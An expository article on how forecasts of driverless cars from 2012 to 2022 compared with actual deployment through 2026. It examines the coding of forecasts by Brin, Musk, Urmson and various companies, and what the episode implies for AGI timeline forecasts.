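# Forecasts of self-driving cars, 2012–2022, and what they show about AGI forecasts

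## What was forecast, and what happened on the roads

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which a computer does some or all of the driving, using cameras and usually also radar, laser sensors and maps. Engineers have built experimental ones since the 1980s. Between 2012 and 2017, carmakers, technology companies and public officials began to predict when such cars would need no driver, and most of the dates they gave were near 2020. In 2020, members of the public could ride in a car with nobody at the wheel in part of one American metropolitan area. Many of the forecasters then gave later dates, and others stopped giving dates.

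People now often cite this episode when arguing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Sceptics of near dates for AGI point out that well-informed, well-funded people were wrong together about self-driving cars. How far the comparison holds depends on exactly what people forecast and on what the cars did after the forecast dates had passed, which was more than short accounts of the episode suggest.

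### What "self-driving" can mean

The industry describes automation with a scale that SAE International, an engineering society, first published in 2014. The scale ranks a car by what the human still has to do, not by how well the car drives.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns, or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Either steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
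| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road throughout, ready to take over without warning |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | May look away, but must take over when the car signals |
| 4 | Drives within a limited area or set of conditions, and stops safely by itself if something fails | Nothing, inside those limits |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

Under this ordering, a Level 4 shuttle that never leaves one campus ranks above a Level 2 car that may steer itself across a continent, because nobody has to watch the shuttle.

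People have used "self-driving" for at least three different products. Tesla sells software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can drive on city streets but leaves the owner responsible throughout the trip, so it is Level 2. A robotaxi, a driverless car that the public can hail, is Level 4 because it works only in districts its operator has chosen. The car that many people pictured in 2015, which could take its owner anywhere while they slept in the back seat, is Level 5. Someone who said in 2015 that self-driving cars would arrive by 2020 was right about the supervised car, barely right about the robotaxi and wrong about the car that goes anywhere. In many of the forecasts, it is unclear which of these the speaker meant.

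### From the desert races to the robotaxis

Modern work on driverless cars grew out of three races that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held between 2004 and 2007. In the first, in March 2004, it offered a million dollars to any team whose vehicle could cross roughly 150 miles of the Mojave Desert on its own. No vehicle finished, and the best covered less than eight miles. Nineteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's car, Stanley, came first. The 2007 race took place on mock city streets with other traffic, and Carnegie Mellon University won. The progress between the first two races impressed the participants, several of whom led the industry over the next decade.

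Sebastian Thrun, who had run the Stanford team, started a self-driving project at Google in January 2009. The *New York Times* revealed it in October 2010, when Google had been testing seven cars on public roads for almost two years. By the end of 2015 the project's cars had driven more than a million miles, and a blind man had ridden alone through Austin, Texas, in a prototype with no steering wheel or pedals.

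Money then came in quickly. Google spent about $1.1 billion on its project between 2009 and 2015. In 2016 General Motors bought Cruise, a San Francisco start-up, for a reported $500 million, and the ride-hailing company Uber paid about $680 million for Otto, a maker of self-driving trucks. Early in 2017 Ford promised $1 billion to another start-up, Argo AI. By then Google's parent company, Alphabet, had turned the Google project into a separate company, Waymo. Most of the forecasts that gave dates near 2020 were made in these years.

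In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, employed to watch the road and take over if needed, was in the driver's seat. Uber halted its tests, and at the end of 2020 it gave up its self-driving unit. Waymo kept expanding. In the month of the crash, Jaguar Land Rover announced that Waymo would buy up to 20,000 of its electric cars, and plans for up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans followed in May. These orders were a kind of forecast, since Waymo presumably expected to have a use for as many as 82,000 vehicles.

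Waymo opened a paid service around Phoenix, Arizona, in December 2018, with safety drivers in most of the cars at first. In October 2020 it opened rides with no one at the wheel to the general public there. The news from the rest of the industry was mostly bad for several years afterwards. Ford and Volkswagen, the main backers of Argo AI, closed it in October 2022, two years after investors had valued it at more than $7 billion. Cruise started a commercial service in San Francisco that year. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended the company's permits and accused it of withholding part of the video of the crash, and the company took all its cars off the streets. Fortune (2024) reported that in August 2024 Cruise was still using human safety drivers in the few markets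 to which it had returned. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

### Driverless services at the end of 2026

The evidence up to 2023 supported the sceptics, but the growth of Waymo's driverless service since then has complicated that verdict. In November 2025 Waymo carried riders without a driver in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Waymo (2026) reported 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times the 2024 total, and over 400,000 a week by February 2026. By October the company claimed more than 500,000 paid rides a week.

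Counts of Waymo's cities differ slightly. Alphabet reported 15 in its October results, according to International Business Times UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) cites a CNN figure of 13 operating areas a month later. The counts may differ because Waymo opens each city to a limited group of riders for months before admitting everyone else. In San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, for instance, it dropped the restriction only on 14 October.

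Recall notices are a good guide to fleet size, because a fault in the driving software tends to affect every car that runs it. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 and nearly 3,900 in June 2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026. That fleet is about a twentieth of the 82,000 vehicles that the 2018 orders allowed for.

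Most of the weekly ride totals are Waymo's own, but in California the company has to file data with a state regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses those filings to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week. This makes the national claim believable, and it means that about seven in ten rides took place in California. Hubbard also finds that the cars now drive nearly half their miles with no passenger aboard. In December 2025, Waymo (2025) said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but the October figure was little more than half of that.

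Self-driving cars still have trouble with situations that most human drivers can handle. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo vehicles drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo withdrew its freeway rides everywhere it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Kelety 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It had already paused them in May over the same kind of mistake. Its city-street service continued.

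Several Waymo cars also failed to stop for school buses with flashing red lights, as American drivers are required to do. Waymo then sent its cars a software fix in late 2025. Most of the violations that federal investigators are now examining happened after that fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

None of this shows that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo compared its record over 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with human benchmarks in five metropolitan areas and found 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury. The analysis is the company's own, though it publishes the data and method. The freeway ban does show that a Level 4 robotaxi is driverless only within set limits, which a regulator can change in a day. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who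 studies the safety of these systems, said in remarks carried by WFTV that losing freeways cuts into airport trips, which he sees as a large part of the business.

Tesla entered the robotaxi business later than Waymo and runs a much smaller service. It began in Austin in June 2025 with a company employee in each car, and started removing them from some cars in January 2026. By November it offered rides with no supervisor aboard in eight metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida, mostly within small parts of each. Its Bay Area service still had a safety driver in every car. Texas records of 21 October listed 811 Tesla vehicles cleared for driverless use, 449 of them Cybercabs, a two-seat model with no steering wheel or pedals. Despite this design, the Cybercab is Level 4 rather than Level 5 because it works only inside its mapped districts. Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 3.3 million miles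 without supervision by October, little more than 1% of the distance Waymo had logged by June. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, started charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026.

The main operators in China are Apollo Go, which belongs to the search company Baidu, and two specialist firms, Pony.ai and WeRide. All three run driverless taxis in districts of large Chinese cities and have begun to expand abroad, notably in the Gulf states. Apollo Go was providing about 250,000 driverless rides a week in late October 2025, by Baidu's own count.

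No company sells or operates a Level 5 car. Private buyers also cannot get a Level 4 car that drives them door to door across an ordinary city and its suburbs, which is roughly what a number of the 2020 forecasts predicted. At the end of 2026, driverless cars are available as taxis in a few dozen cities around the world. Thousands are on the road, whereas planners in 2018 had allowed for tens of thousands.

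### Arrival year, horizon and median date

Reducing each forecast to a few numbers makes it easier to compare forecasts made by different people at different times. A forecast's statement date is the day it was made, and its *arrival year* is the calendar year in which the event is predicted to happen. In April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by 2020, so that forecast's arrival year is 2020.

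The *horizon* is the number of years from the statement date to the arrival year. Suppose a carmaker announces in 2015 that it will sell a driverless car in 2020, and in 2018 that it will do so in 2023. Both forecasts have a horizon of five years, so the horizon alone doesn't show that the arrival year has slipped by three years. By the firm's own estimate, three years of work have brought the car no nearer.

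Careful forecasters usually give probabilities instead of a single year. A useful summary of their forecasts is the *median date*, the date by which they give the event a 50% chance of having happened. Someone who puts the chance of a Level 5 car at 20% by 2030, 50% by 2038 and 80% by 2060 has a median date of 2038. They think the car is as likely to come after 2038 as by then, so if 2038 passes without one, that alone does not show that they forecast badly. A company that promises a product for 2020 is making a different kind of claim, and treating its date as a median would be unfair to either the company or the forecasters.

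With these measures, we can plot the forecasts on a chart, with the date of each statement on the horizontal axis and the predicted arrival year on the vertical axis. If forecasters generally kept to the same arrival year until it passed, the points lie along a level line. If they pushed the arrival year back by one year for every year that passed, the line rises steadily. If there was a boom followed by a reversal, the arrival years fall for a time and then rise. We can then see which pattern forecasts of driverless cars followed between 2012 and 2022, and whether forecasts of AGI since 2020 have followed the same one.

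## Collecting the forecasts and making them comparable

Plotting each forecast as a point on a chart requires judgment, because news stories about driverless cars seldom give a date, a product and a degree of confidence together. Two careful people can plot the same remark in different places. In a series of a few dozen forecasts, a handful of such differences can change the slope of the trend line.

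### What to record

The statement date should be the day the person spoke, not the day an article appeared. In October 2015 Elon Musk told an audience at Stanford that fully autonomous cars were about three years away. Electrek's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk drops his prediction of full autonomous driving* (2015) reported both this forecast and a newer one of two years on 21 December. If both were dated from the article, Musk would appear to have given two forecasts on one day, when he had cut a year from his forecast in about two months.

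The speaker and the speaker's employer need separate columns because people change firms. Musk gave at least four dates between October 2014 and December 2015, so a chart that counts every statement equally gives him more weight than people who made fewer forecasts. Keeping only each speaker's last statement in a calendar year mostly corrects this.

The exact event is the hardest part of a forecast to pin down. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks shows how to define one so that anyone can check the forecast. After Musk predicted in April 2019 that there would be a million robotaxis, Brooks proposed counting the Tesla taxis operating on 31 December 2020 with no safety driver, on ordinary streets among human drivers, that the public could pay to take where they liked. He predicted there would be none.

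Most forecasters were vaguer, and some made predictions about more than one product. In September 2013 Musk predicted that Teslas would drive themselves for 90% of miles within three years. A year later he brought this forward to 2015 but sounded sure only about highways, according to Ackerman's *Musk Promises 90% Autopilot for Teslas in 2015, Doesn't Say How*. At about the same time he predicted that a car people could sleep in was five or six years away. If a collector records the 90% forecast as one of full autonomy, Musk will wrongly appear to have pushed his date back by about five years in the middle of the boom.

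The arrival year is usually the year of the statement plus the number of years given, so "within five years", said in February 2015, becomes 2020. If the speaker gives a range, the record should include both ends. Almost no one gave a probability for self-driving cars, but AGI forecasters often do, so the comparison needs a column for it.

The last column separates forecasts from company targets. Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving project, often mentioned his son when asked about dates. Fortune (2015) asked him that October when people would be able to buy the car. He said that his son was 12 and that "my goal is for him not to need a driver's license". The magazine reasonably inferred a four-year horizon, since Californians can drive at 16, but Urmson had stated a goal, not a forecast.

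### Two collections

Alexander Hars compiled *Autonomous car forecasts* by hand on his website, Driverless Future. Its 26 entries run from September 2012 to October 2017, and each has a short explanation and a dated source. Hars kept old entries when he added new ones, so the list preserves what people said before their predicted dates arrived, which is a major advantage over lists compiled after 2020.

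Hars gives no rule for choosing entries, beyond calling them the most recent predictions. Coverage is uneven, with eight entries from 2016 and only two from 2017. Some revisions are also missing. Two entries from 2013 give Nissan's date as 2020, but the list omits the 2018 date in the title of a 2014 post on Brad Templeton's blog, *Conan O'Brien's Google Car, Nissan in 2018 and more*. The list can show dates coming closer, but it stops five months before the fatal crash in Tempe, too early to show much of a reversal.

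About half the entries concern the speaker's own product. Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, made one forecast about the market in general and one about Ford. In February 2015 he expected fully autonomous cars on the market within five years but was reluctant to say that Ford would make one. In August 2016 he announced that Ford would offer cars without steering wheels or pedals to fleet operators by 2021. Other entries are of neither kind, such as the engineering society IEEE's estimate that up to 75% of vehicles would be autonomous by 2040. Plotting that date beside Nissan's 2020 would make IEEE look twenty years more cautious than Nissan, although they were forecasting different things. None of the 26 entries gives a probability.

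Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues, in *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, used a fixed search instead. They searched three databases for peer-reviewed articles published between January 1990 and September 2022, and a fourth for transport reports. The searches returned 2,421 results. They discarded duplicates, papers from unrelated fields (such as underwater vehicles), papers on narrow engineering problems and findings from outside the United States. That left 633 texts to read in full, of which 100 contained a date for passenger cars.

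Most of those 100 only repeated somebody else's forecast, and counting the repeats would have made one much-quoted date look like a consensus. The reviewers therefore followed the citations back to the originals and ended with 43 sources containing 67 timelines.

They then sorted the timelines by event: when the technology would be ready, when people could buy or use it, and what share of the market it would have. Of the 67 timelines, 26 concern market share and six concern the automated highways that engineers planned between the 1960s and the 1990s. That leaves only 35 for when a modern self-driving car would be ready or available, which is a small number for a year-by-year chart.

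The reviewers labelled the start of a range "optimistic" and its end "conservative". They evidently put single-year forecasts in the optimistic column too, since that column has 27 entries for commercial availability and the conservative column has seven. The optimistic column therefore mixes best guesses with the early ends of ranges, so its average is probably somewhat too early. Where a source did not name an automation level, the reviewers inferred one from the context.

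Agrawal and colleagues found too many company statements to search systematically, so they gathered a sample from news stories and press releases of 2010 to 2022. They aimed to cover every major firm operating in the United States, but warn that the sample is not exhaustive and may be biased. It contains 36 forecasts, six of them from Tesla. Some of the dates they assigned are on the early side. For example, they coded a forecast that Musk made in January 2016 as 2018, although the headline they cite gives 24 to 36 months, which runs to January 2019. The sample supports their finding that companies were more optimistic than researchers, but a difference of a year or so between the two groups could come from coding alone.

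### Brin, Musk and Urmson

On 25 September 2012, California's governor came to Google's headquarters to sign a law on testing driverless cars. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said there that people could "count on one hand" the years until they could experience the technology, according to the Mountain View Voice (2012). He also said a broad group of employees would test the cars within a year and the public would get them several years later.

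Others reported a stronger promise. Consumer Watchdog's *Jerry Brown Signs Driverless Car Bill* said the technology would be "widely available" within those years. John Naughton (2012), in *Google's self-guided car isn't just about automobiles*, wrote that Google intended to bring the cars to market in five years. Agrawal and colleagues record the promise as "before 2017". Hars records it as 2018 because he added five years to the date of the employee tests, which he expected in 2013. His list cites his own blog post from the following week, *Chinese company to commercialize driverless cars?*, so it is a step removed from the speech.

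The disagreement over which event Brin forecast matters more than the disagreement over the year. He was nearly right if people only had to experience a driverless car, since a blind man rode alone in one through Austin in 2015, but badly wrong if the cars had to be widely available. The most defensible entry is a company target of 2017 for a member of the public to take a ride.

Musk's forecast of October 2014 gave separate dates for the technology and its approval. He told Bloomberg TV that a car in which the owner could sleep was five or six years away, meaning 2019 or 2020. He expected regulators to need another two or three years, HuffPost reported, which puts approval between 2021 and 2023. HuffPost opened its article with 2023, the latest of these years, and Hars uses the same year in his headline. Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* quotes Musk as saying "maybe" and "I think", but Hars's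 version omits both hedges.

Hars's headline for September 2015 gives 2018 for a fully autonomous Tesla and 2021 for approval. Compared like for like, Musk's readiness date and his latest approval date had each moved about two years closer, as Hars notes in the text of the entry. Plotting the first year in each headline would instead show a five-year cut, from 2023 to 2018, which would more than double the size of the revision and exaggerate the boom. Fortune (2015) made the comparison correctly that December by setting one readiness date against another.

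By 2019 Urmson was running another self-driving company, Aurora. In a June interview with Slate, quoted in Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, he expected "a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles" within five years and said it would take 30 to 50 years until driverless cars were everywhere. He combined the two forecasts in one sentence for the sensor maker Velodyne Lidar. They are compatible because they describe the start and end of a gradual spread.

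Brooks had seen only the longer figure, in a magazine article that May. He read it as a date for Level 5 and argued that AGI must be further off still. A reader objected, citing several of Urmson's near-term forecasts. Brooks answered that the early cars would work only in limited areas and so would not be Level 5. He was right about the early cars, but none of the Urmson statements he and the reader exchanged mentions Level 5. Urmson was describing how long the technology would take to phase in, so coding the longer figure as a date for Level 5 attributes to him a forecast he did not make.

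In the reader's quotations, Urmson expected in March 2019 that tens of thousands of vehicles would be on the road within five years. By December he expected "the first few hundred or thousand" within about five years, according to Sequoia Capital's *MEET Chris* (2019). A chart of arrival years would miss this drop of at least tenfold in the number of vehicles, so any quantity in a forecast needs its own column.

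Agrawal and colleagues list Urmson's remark about his son under Google, as a prediction that self-driving cars would be ubiquitous by 2019, and his later forecast under Aurora. Anyone who sorts their table by company will miss that Urmson revised his view. The Aurora entry predicts "self-driving" taxis on the road by 2024, but Agrawal and colleagues define a self-driving vehicle as one with a safety driver aboard. Uber had been running such taxis in Pittsburgh since 2016, according to their table, so the forecast, as they recorded it, had already come true when Urmson made it.

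Coded separately, the three men's statements give five rows:

| Speaker and statement date | Event | Arrival year | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, September 2012 | Members of the public can ride in Google's driverless car | 2017 | Company target |
| Musk, October 2014 | A car can drive while its owner sleeps | 2019–2020 | Forecast |
| Musk, October 2014 | Regulators approve such a car | 2021–2023 | Forecast |
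| Urmson, June 2019 | A few hundred or a few thousand driverless vehicles are in service | 2024 | Forecast |
| Urmson, June 2019 | Driverless vehicles are everywhere | 2049–2069 | Forecast |

### Whose forecasts are missing

Even good coding cannot recover forecasts that nobody wrote down, and reporters tend to prefer bold dates. Fortune noted in October 2015 that most car executives expected a commercial autonomous car to be a decade or more away. Of Hars's thirteen entries from 2015 and 2016, only two put arrival that far away, and they came from the US transportation secretary and the head of Uber, not from carmakers. Fortune's statement is a reporter's summary and not a count, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the list's arrival years are too early to represent what carmakers expected, at least during the boom years.

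Round numbers distort the series differently. Recorded Future, a company that uses software to gather predictions from the web, found a cluster of predictions for 2020 and called it a "nice round date". A speaker with only a vague idea of the timing might give 2020 as the date in 2013 and again in 2016. Such repetition flattens the trend in predicted dates and can make a habit of speech look like a steady belief.

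Cautious people often give no year. Karl Brauer, a car-industry analyst, told HuffPost in 2014 that full autonomy would come as a "slow progression, both legally and psychologically", which can't be plotted. In 2018 Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said that a Level 5 car would never exist. Agrawal and colleagues mention this in their text but leave it out of their table. Such omissions again skew the series towards early dates. Recording "never" as an answer and taking the median can correct part of this bias, because a median, unlike an average, can include a forecast later than every date on the chart. Unusually for a sceptic, Brooks published dated predictions in January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050 (Brooks, 2023, *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*).

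Lists of failed predictions have a worse fault, since their compilers choose only forecasts that failed. The magazine article that Brooks quotes lists Musk's missed dates from 2015, 2016 and 2017. Such a list would be unlikely to include Urmson's forecast of a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles by 2024. That forecast was roughly right for the industry, as Waymo alone had about 3,000 driverless cars by December 2025. Lists of failures therefore make forecasters look less accurate than they were. They also skew the series toward early dates, because those are the dates that have already failed.

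After 2018 the main problem is missing forecasts. Agrawal and colleagues' sample of company forecasts has 16 from 2016 and 2017 but only seven from 2020 to 2022. In the meantime, Uber and Lyft had sold their self-driving units. In its last forecast, from 2021, Ford promised a commercial ride-hailing service in 2022, the year in which Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI. A firm that gives up has in effect moved its date back by many years, but it seldom announces a new one, so the later points come mostly from companies that still had reason to hope. The line after 2018 is therefore too low, and the reversal looks smaller than it was. Marking each closure on the chart at the date the firm stopped at least shows where the missing forecasts would have been.

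## What companies said, year by year

Companies made 23 of the 26 forecasts that Alexander Hars collected on Driverless Future. Two of the 23 did not predict when a car that needs no driver would arrive. Toyota promised only highway driving, by 2020, and Uber's chief executive gave 2030 as the year when the firm's whole fleet would be driverless. The other 21 are grouped below by the year in which the company made the forecast. The median is the middle of the companies' dates, not a year that anyone gave a 50% chance. The horizon is the median minus the year of the statement.

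| Year | Companies and their arrival years | Median arrival year | Horizon (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Google 2017, Intel 2022, Continental 2025 | 2022 | 10 |
| 2013 | Nissan 2020, Nissan 2020 | 2020 | 7 |
| 2014 | Audi 2017, Tesla 2020, Jaguar Land Rover 2024, Daimler 2025 | 2022 | 8 |
| 2015 | Tesla 2018, Ford 2020 | 2019 | 4 |
| 2016 | nuTonomy 2018, Baidu 2019, Delphi and Mobileye 2019, Volkswagen 2019, Ford 2020, GM 2020, BMW 2021, Ford 2021 | 2019.5 | 3.5 |
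| 2017 | Audi 2020, Nvidia 2021 | 2020.5 | 3.5 |

Some of these medians depend on coding choices. For Tesla in 2014, the table uses the later end of Musk's range for when the car would be ready. Using his latest date for approval, 2023, would raise the 2014 median to 2023.5. Adding Toyota and Uber would move the 2015 median from 2019 to 2020. In 2016, two Ford executives gave dates, and counting only the later one would lower the 2016 median to 2019.

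The small number of rows is a bigger worry. Both dates from 2013 come from Nissan, and only 2016 has more than four.

### How much of the shortening was revision

In 2012 the middle company date was ten years away, and in 2016 it was three and a half. Anyone who looked only at those horizons would conclude that forecasts had shortened sharply. But a horizon shrinks by a year every year even when nobody changes their mind, so its change has two parts:

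change in horizon = change in arrival year − years elapsed

Between 2012 and 2016 the median arrival year moved from 2022 to 2019.5, so the sum is −6.5 = −2.5 − 4. The passing of the calendar accounts for four of the 6.5 years. Revision accounts for the other 2.5, a little under 40%. The split changes a good deal with the starting year:

| Period | Change in horizon | Due to the calendar | Due to revision |
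|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2016 | −6.5 | −4 | −2.5 |
| 2013 to 2016 | −3.5 | −3 | −0.5 |
| 2014 to 2016 | −4.5 | −2 | −2.5 |

The last period looks most like a rush of optimism, because in 2014 Jaguar Land Rover and Daimler both gave dates in the mid-2020s. Hars recorded no other dates from either company, so his list doesn't show whether their forecasts changed.

Even the 2.5-year revision since 2012 is uncertain, because the 2012 median is based on three dates and dropping any one of them changes it. Without the date from Continental, a parts supplier, the median falls to 2019.5 and there is no revision. Without Google's date, the median rises to 2023.5 and the revision grows to four years.

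The sample that Agrawal and colleagues gathered suggests the opposite, that companies moved the predicted arrival year slightly later during the boom. The median predicted year was 2021 for forecasts made in both 2016 and 2017. The sample has only two forecasts from 2012, Google's "before 2017" and Intel's 2022, with a midpoint of about 2019. However, two forecasts are too few for a reliable baseline, and the sample includes Level 3 cars and highway systems.

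Following the same company over time is a better check. Tesla brought its date forward by about two years between 2014 and 2015, while Audi pushed its date back. In October 2014 an Audi manager said that the next A8 would drive itself with full autonomy in 2017. In January 2017 the head of Audi of America gave 2020 for a car that really would drive itself. Ford's date moved from 2020 to 2021, although the earlier date was a guess about the market and the later one was a promise about Ford's own car.

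Nissan promised in 2013 to sell fully autonomous cars by 2020. In 2016 its chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, kept the 2020 date only for a car with a safety driver, as Agrawal and colleagues coded his remark, and gave 2025 for one without. Continental kept its date of 2025 but narrowed its forecast from fully autonomous driving to automated driving on highways. Of these five companies, only Tesla moved its date closer.

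Most of the fall in the median came from companies new to the list. NuTonomy, a start-up planning driverless taxis in Singapore, joined in 2016 with a date of 2018. The suppliers Delphi and Mobileye, the search company Baidu and an executive at Volkswagen joined the same year, all with 2019. Thirteen of the 21 dates in the table fall between 2019 and 2021, and companies gave dates in that range every year except 2012. Horizons shortened sharply, mainly because 2020 was getting nearer and more companies were naming a year close to it.

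The arrival year can also hide growing confidence. A company that in 2016 still forecast an arrival year of 2020 was claiming that its work had gone to plan. Some forecasts also became firmer. Ford moved from a guess to a promise while pushing its date back a year. A chart of arrival years shows only the delay, though most people at the time would have heard a bolder forecast.

### Slips, distant dates and withdrawals after 2017

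In 2018 the accounting firm BDO averaged the dates that companies had announced for driverless cars. Robotics and Automation News' *New study by BDO shows when driverless cars will arrive* gives the average as 11 June 2021 for carmakers and 14 March 2020 for ride-hailing services and technology suppliers. These averages probably mix new promises with old ones. Still, in the year of the fatal crash in Tempe, carmakers' dates were on average only about three years away.

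After this, the yearly median stops being useful because there are too few forecasts to show a reliable trend. Agrawal and colleagues have 14 company forecasts from 2018 to 2022, and the medians for those five years are 2020, 2020.5, 2023, 2022 and 2042. The 2042 median comes from a single remark. Excluding Level 3 and highway-only systems leaves only one forecast from 2018, by Hyundai, and moves that year's median from 2020 to 2030.

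The individual cases are more informative. People use "reversal" when a company delays its date by a year or two, when it sets a new date a decade or more away, and when it withdraws, meaning that it stops giving dates or gives up the work.

Short delays were common. The electric vehicle maker Rivian moved its date for automated highway driving from 2020 to perhaps 2022. BMW had aimed to produce cars with Level 3 to Level 5 automation by 2021, but in 2021 it gave a new date of 2022, for Level 3 only.

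The consultancy McKinsey has the best evidence on how forecast dates slipped, because it asked industry executives similar questions in three surveys. *What's next for autonomous vehicles?* reports the first, which surveyed 75 executives in 2021. *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* reports the second, from 2023, and *Where to next?* reports the third, from about two years later.

| Event | 2021 survey | 2023 survey | Third survey |
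|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis at large scale | 2026 or later | 2029 or 2030 | 2030 |
| Level 4 city driving in private cars | Not reported | 2030 | 2032 |
| Driverless trucks commercially viable | 2026 or later | 2028–2031 | 2032 |

The 2023 robotaxi answer has two values because McKinsey first published it as "by 2030" and later gave it as 2029. Between 2021 and 2023, the dates slipped by two to three years on average, so by the executives' own estimates the industry had come no nearer to its goals. Over the next two years, the average slip was one to two years. Robotaxis slipped by a year at most, so the expected wait for them shortened, while city driving in private cars slipped by two years and remained as far off as before.

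General Motors is the usual example of a company that gave a distant date. In 2021 its chief executive, Mary Barra, said that GM would sell self-driving cars to individuals by 2030. Its subsidiary Cruise had earlier aimed to launch a city taxi service at scale by 2019. These dates are for different products, so a chart that plots both under GM shows an eleven-year delay that may not have happened. Neither collection has an earlier GM date for selling self-driving cars to individuals, which is probably harder than running a city taxi service, so 2030 may be GM's first forecast for it.

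In 2018, Hyundai gave 2030 as its date for Level 4 cars. In 2019, it gave 2021 for self-driving cars, built with Aurora, in a few "smart cities". Because the second forecast was narrower, plotting the two dates together misleadingly suggests that Hyundai became much more optimistic during the downturn.

The 2042 entry is for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Agrawal and colleagues record a 2022 prediction from Zoox that the necessary technology was 20 to 30 years away. That is hard to reconcile with Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Robotaxi Arm Zoox Coming ‘Sooner Than People Expect’*, which reports that in September 2022 Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, expected driverless vehicles in cities "sooner than people expect" and declined to give a date. Two years later, *Zoox CEO says robotaxis are still several years away* (Mathews, 2024) reported that the chief executive still thought robotaxis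 in New York were several years off. That estimate was for one very difficult city, and it was still far shorter than 20 to 30 years. The prediction of 20 to 30 years may have concerned driverless cars everywhere, as Chris Urmson's 30 to 50 years did. It should not count as Zoox's date for its own service, which began charging passengers in 2026.

Cruise dropped its launch date more than five years before GM left the robotaxi business. In April 2019 Barra declined to repeat the goal of a launch that year. *GM Cruise to Delay Commercial Launch of Self-Driving Cars to Beyond 2019* (White, 2019) reports that Cruise's chief executive, Dan Ammann, abandoned the goal on 24 July without naming a new date. A collector of forecasts can therefore record only "later than 2019" for that day. Axios' *GM's Cruise* (2019) describes the delay as consistent with Barra's vow not to deploy the cars until GM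 could prove them safer than a human driver, which would mean the target had always been conditional. Cruise started a commercial service in 2022. After the pedestrian accident of 2023, GM shelved the Origin, the vehicle Cruise had designed for driverless rides. Barra explained that the company wanted to "get rid of that risk" (Fortune, 2024).

Ford's retreat was more gradual. Jim Hackett replaced Mark Fields as chief executive in May 2017, and *Ford CEO Hackett Sets Aside 2021 Autonomous Vehicle Deadline* (Meyer, 2017) reports that he was reviewing the plan for 2021 by August. "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles," Hackett told an audience in Detroit in April 2019. *Ford CEO Jim Hackett Tamps Down Expectations for First Autonomous Vehicles* (Transport Topics) reports that he kept the date but said the car's uses would be narrow and confined to set areas. The-set area limit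 was partly a restatement, since a Level 4 taxi only ever works in set areas. On a chart of arrival years, Ford moves from 2021 to 2022, the date in its last forecast, and then disappears when Argo AI closes. The one-year delay is the only revision visible on the chart, but it matters less than the narrower plans and the closure.

Reports that companies had dropped their target dates also need checking. Jalopnik's *Ford CEO* (10 April 2019) listed Tesla among the companies that no longer had firm dates. Twelve days later, Musk predicted a million robotaxis by 2020.

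### Musk's dates, 2013 to 2026

Musk gave dates far more often than anyone else in either collection, so he can have a series of his own. His forecast of September 2013 covered only 90% of miles, which leaves October 2014 as the start of the series for full autonomy. These are some of his statements since then:

| Statement | What he expected | Arrival year | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Owner can sleep while the car drives | 2019–2020 | 5–6 years |
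| September 2015 | Fully autonomous Tesla is ready | 2018 | 3 years |
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy | 2017 | 2 years |
| June 2016 | Complete autonomy | 2018 | Under 2 years |
| April 2017 | Owner can sleep while the car drives | 2019 | 2 years |
| November 2018 | Full self-driving as a general solution | 2019 | 1 year |
| July 2020 | Basic functions of Level 5 are complete | 2020 | Under 1 year |
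| January 2021 | Car drives more reliably than a human | 2021 | Under 1 year |
| July 2023 | Full self-driving at Level 4 or 5 | 2023 | Under 1 year |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | 2025 | About 1 year |
| April 2025 | Owner can sleep while the car drives, in many US cities | 2025 | Under 1 year |
| January 2026 | Fully autonomous cars across a quarter to half of the US | 2026 | Under 1 year |

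Musk's forecast horizon had shrunk to two years by the end of 2015, and since late 2018 it has mostly been about a year or less. Between December 2015 and January 2026, his predicted arrival date slipped nine years, from 2017 to 2026. About ten years passed in that time, so his horizon shortened by only about one year. By contrast, the companies' median date moved little between 2012 and 2016, so their horizon shrank as time passed.

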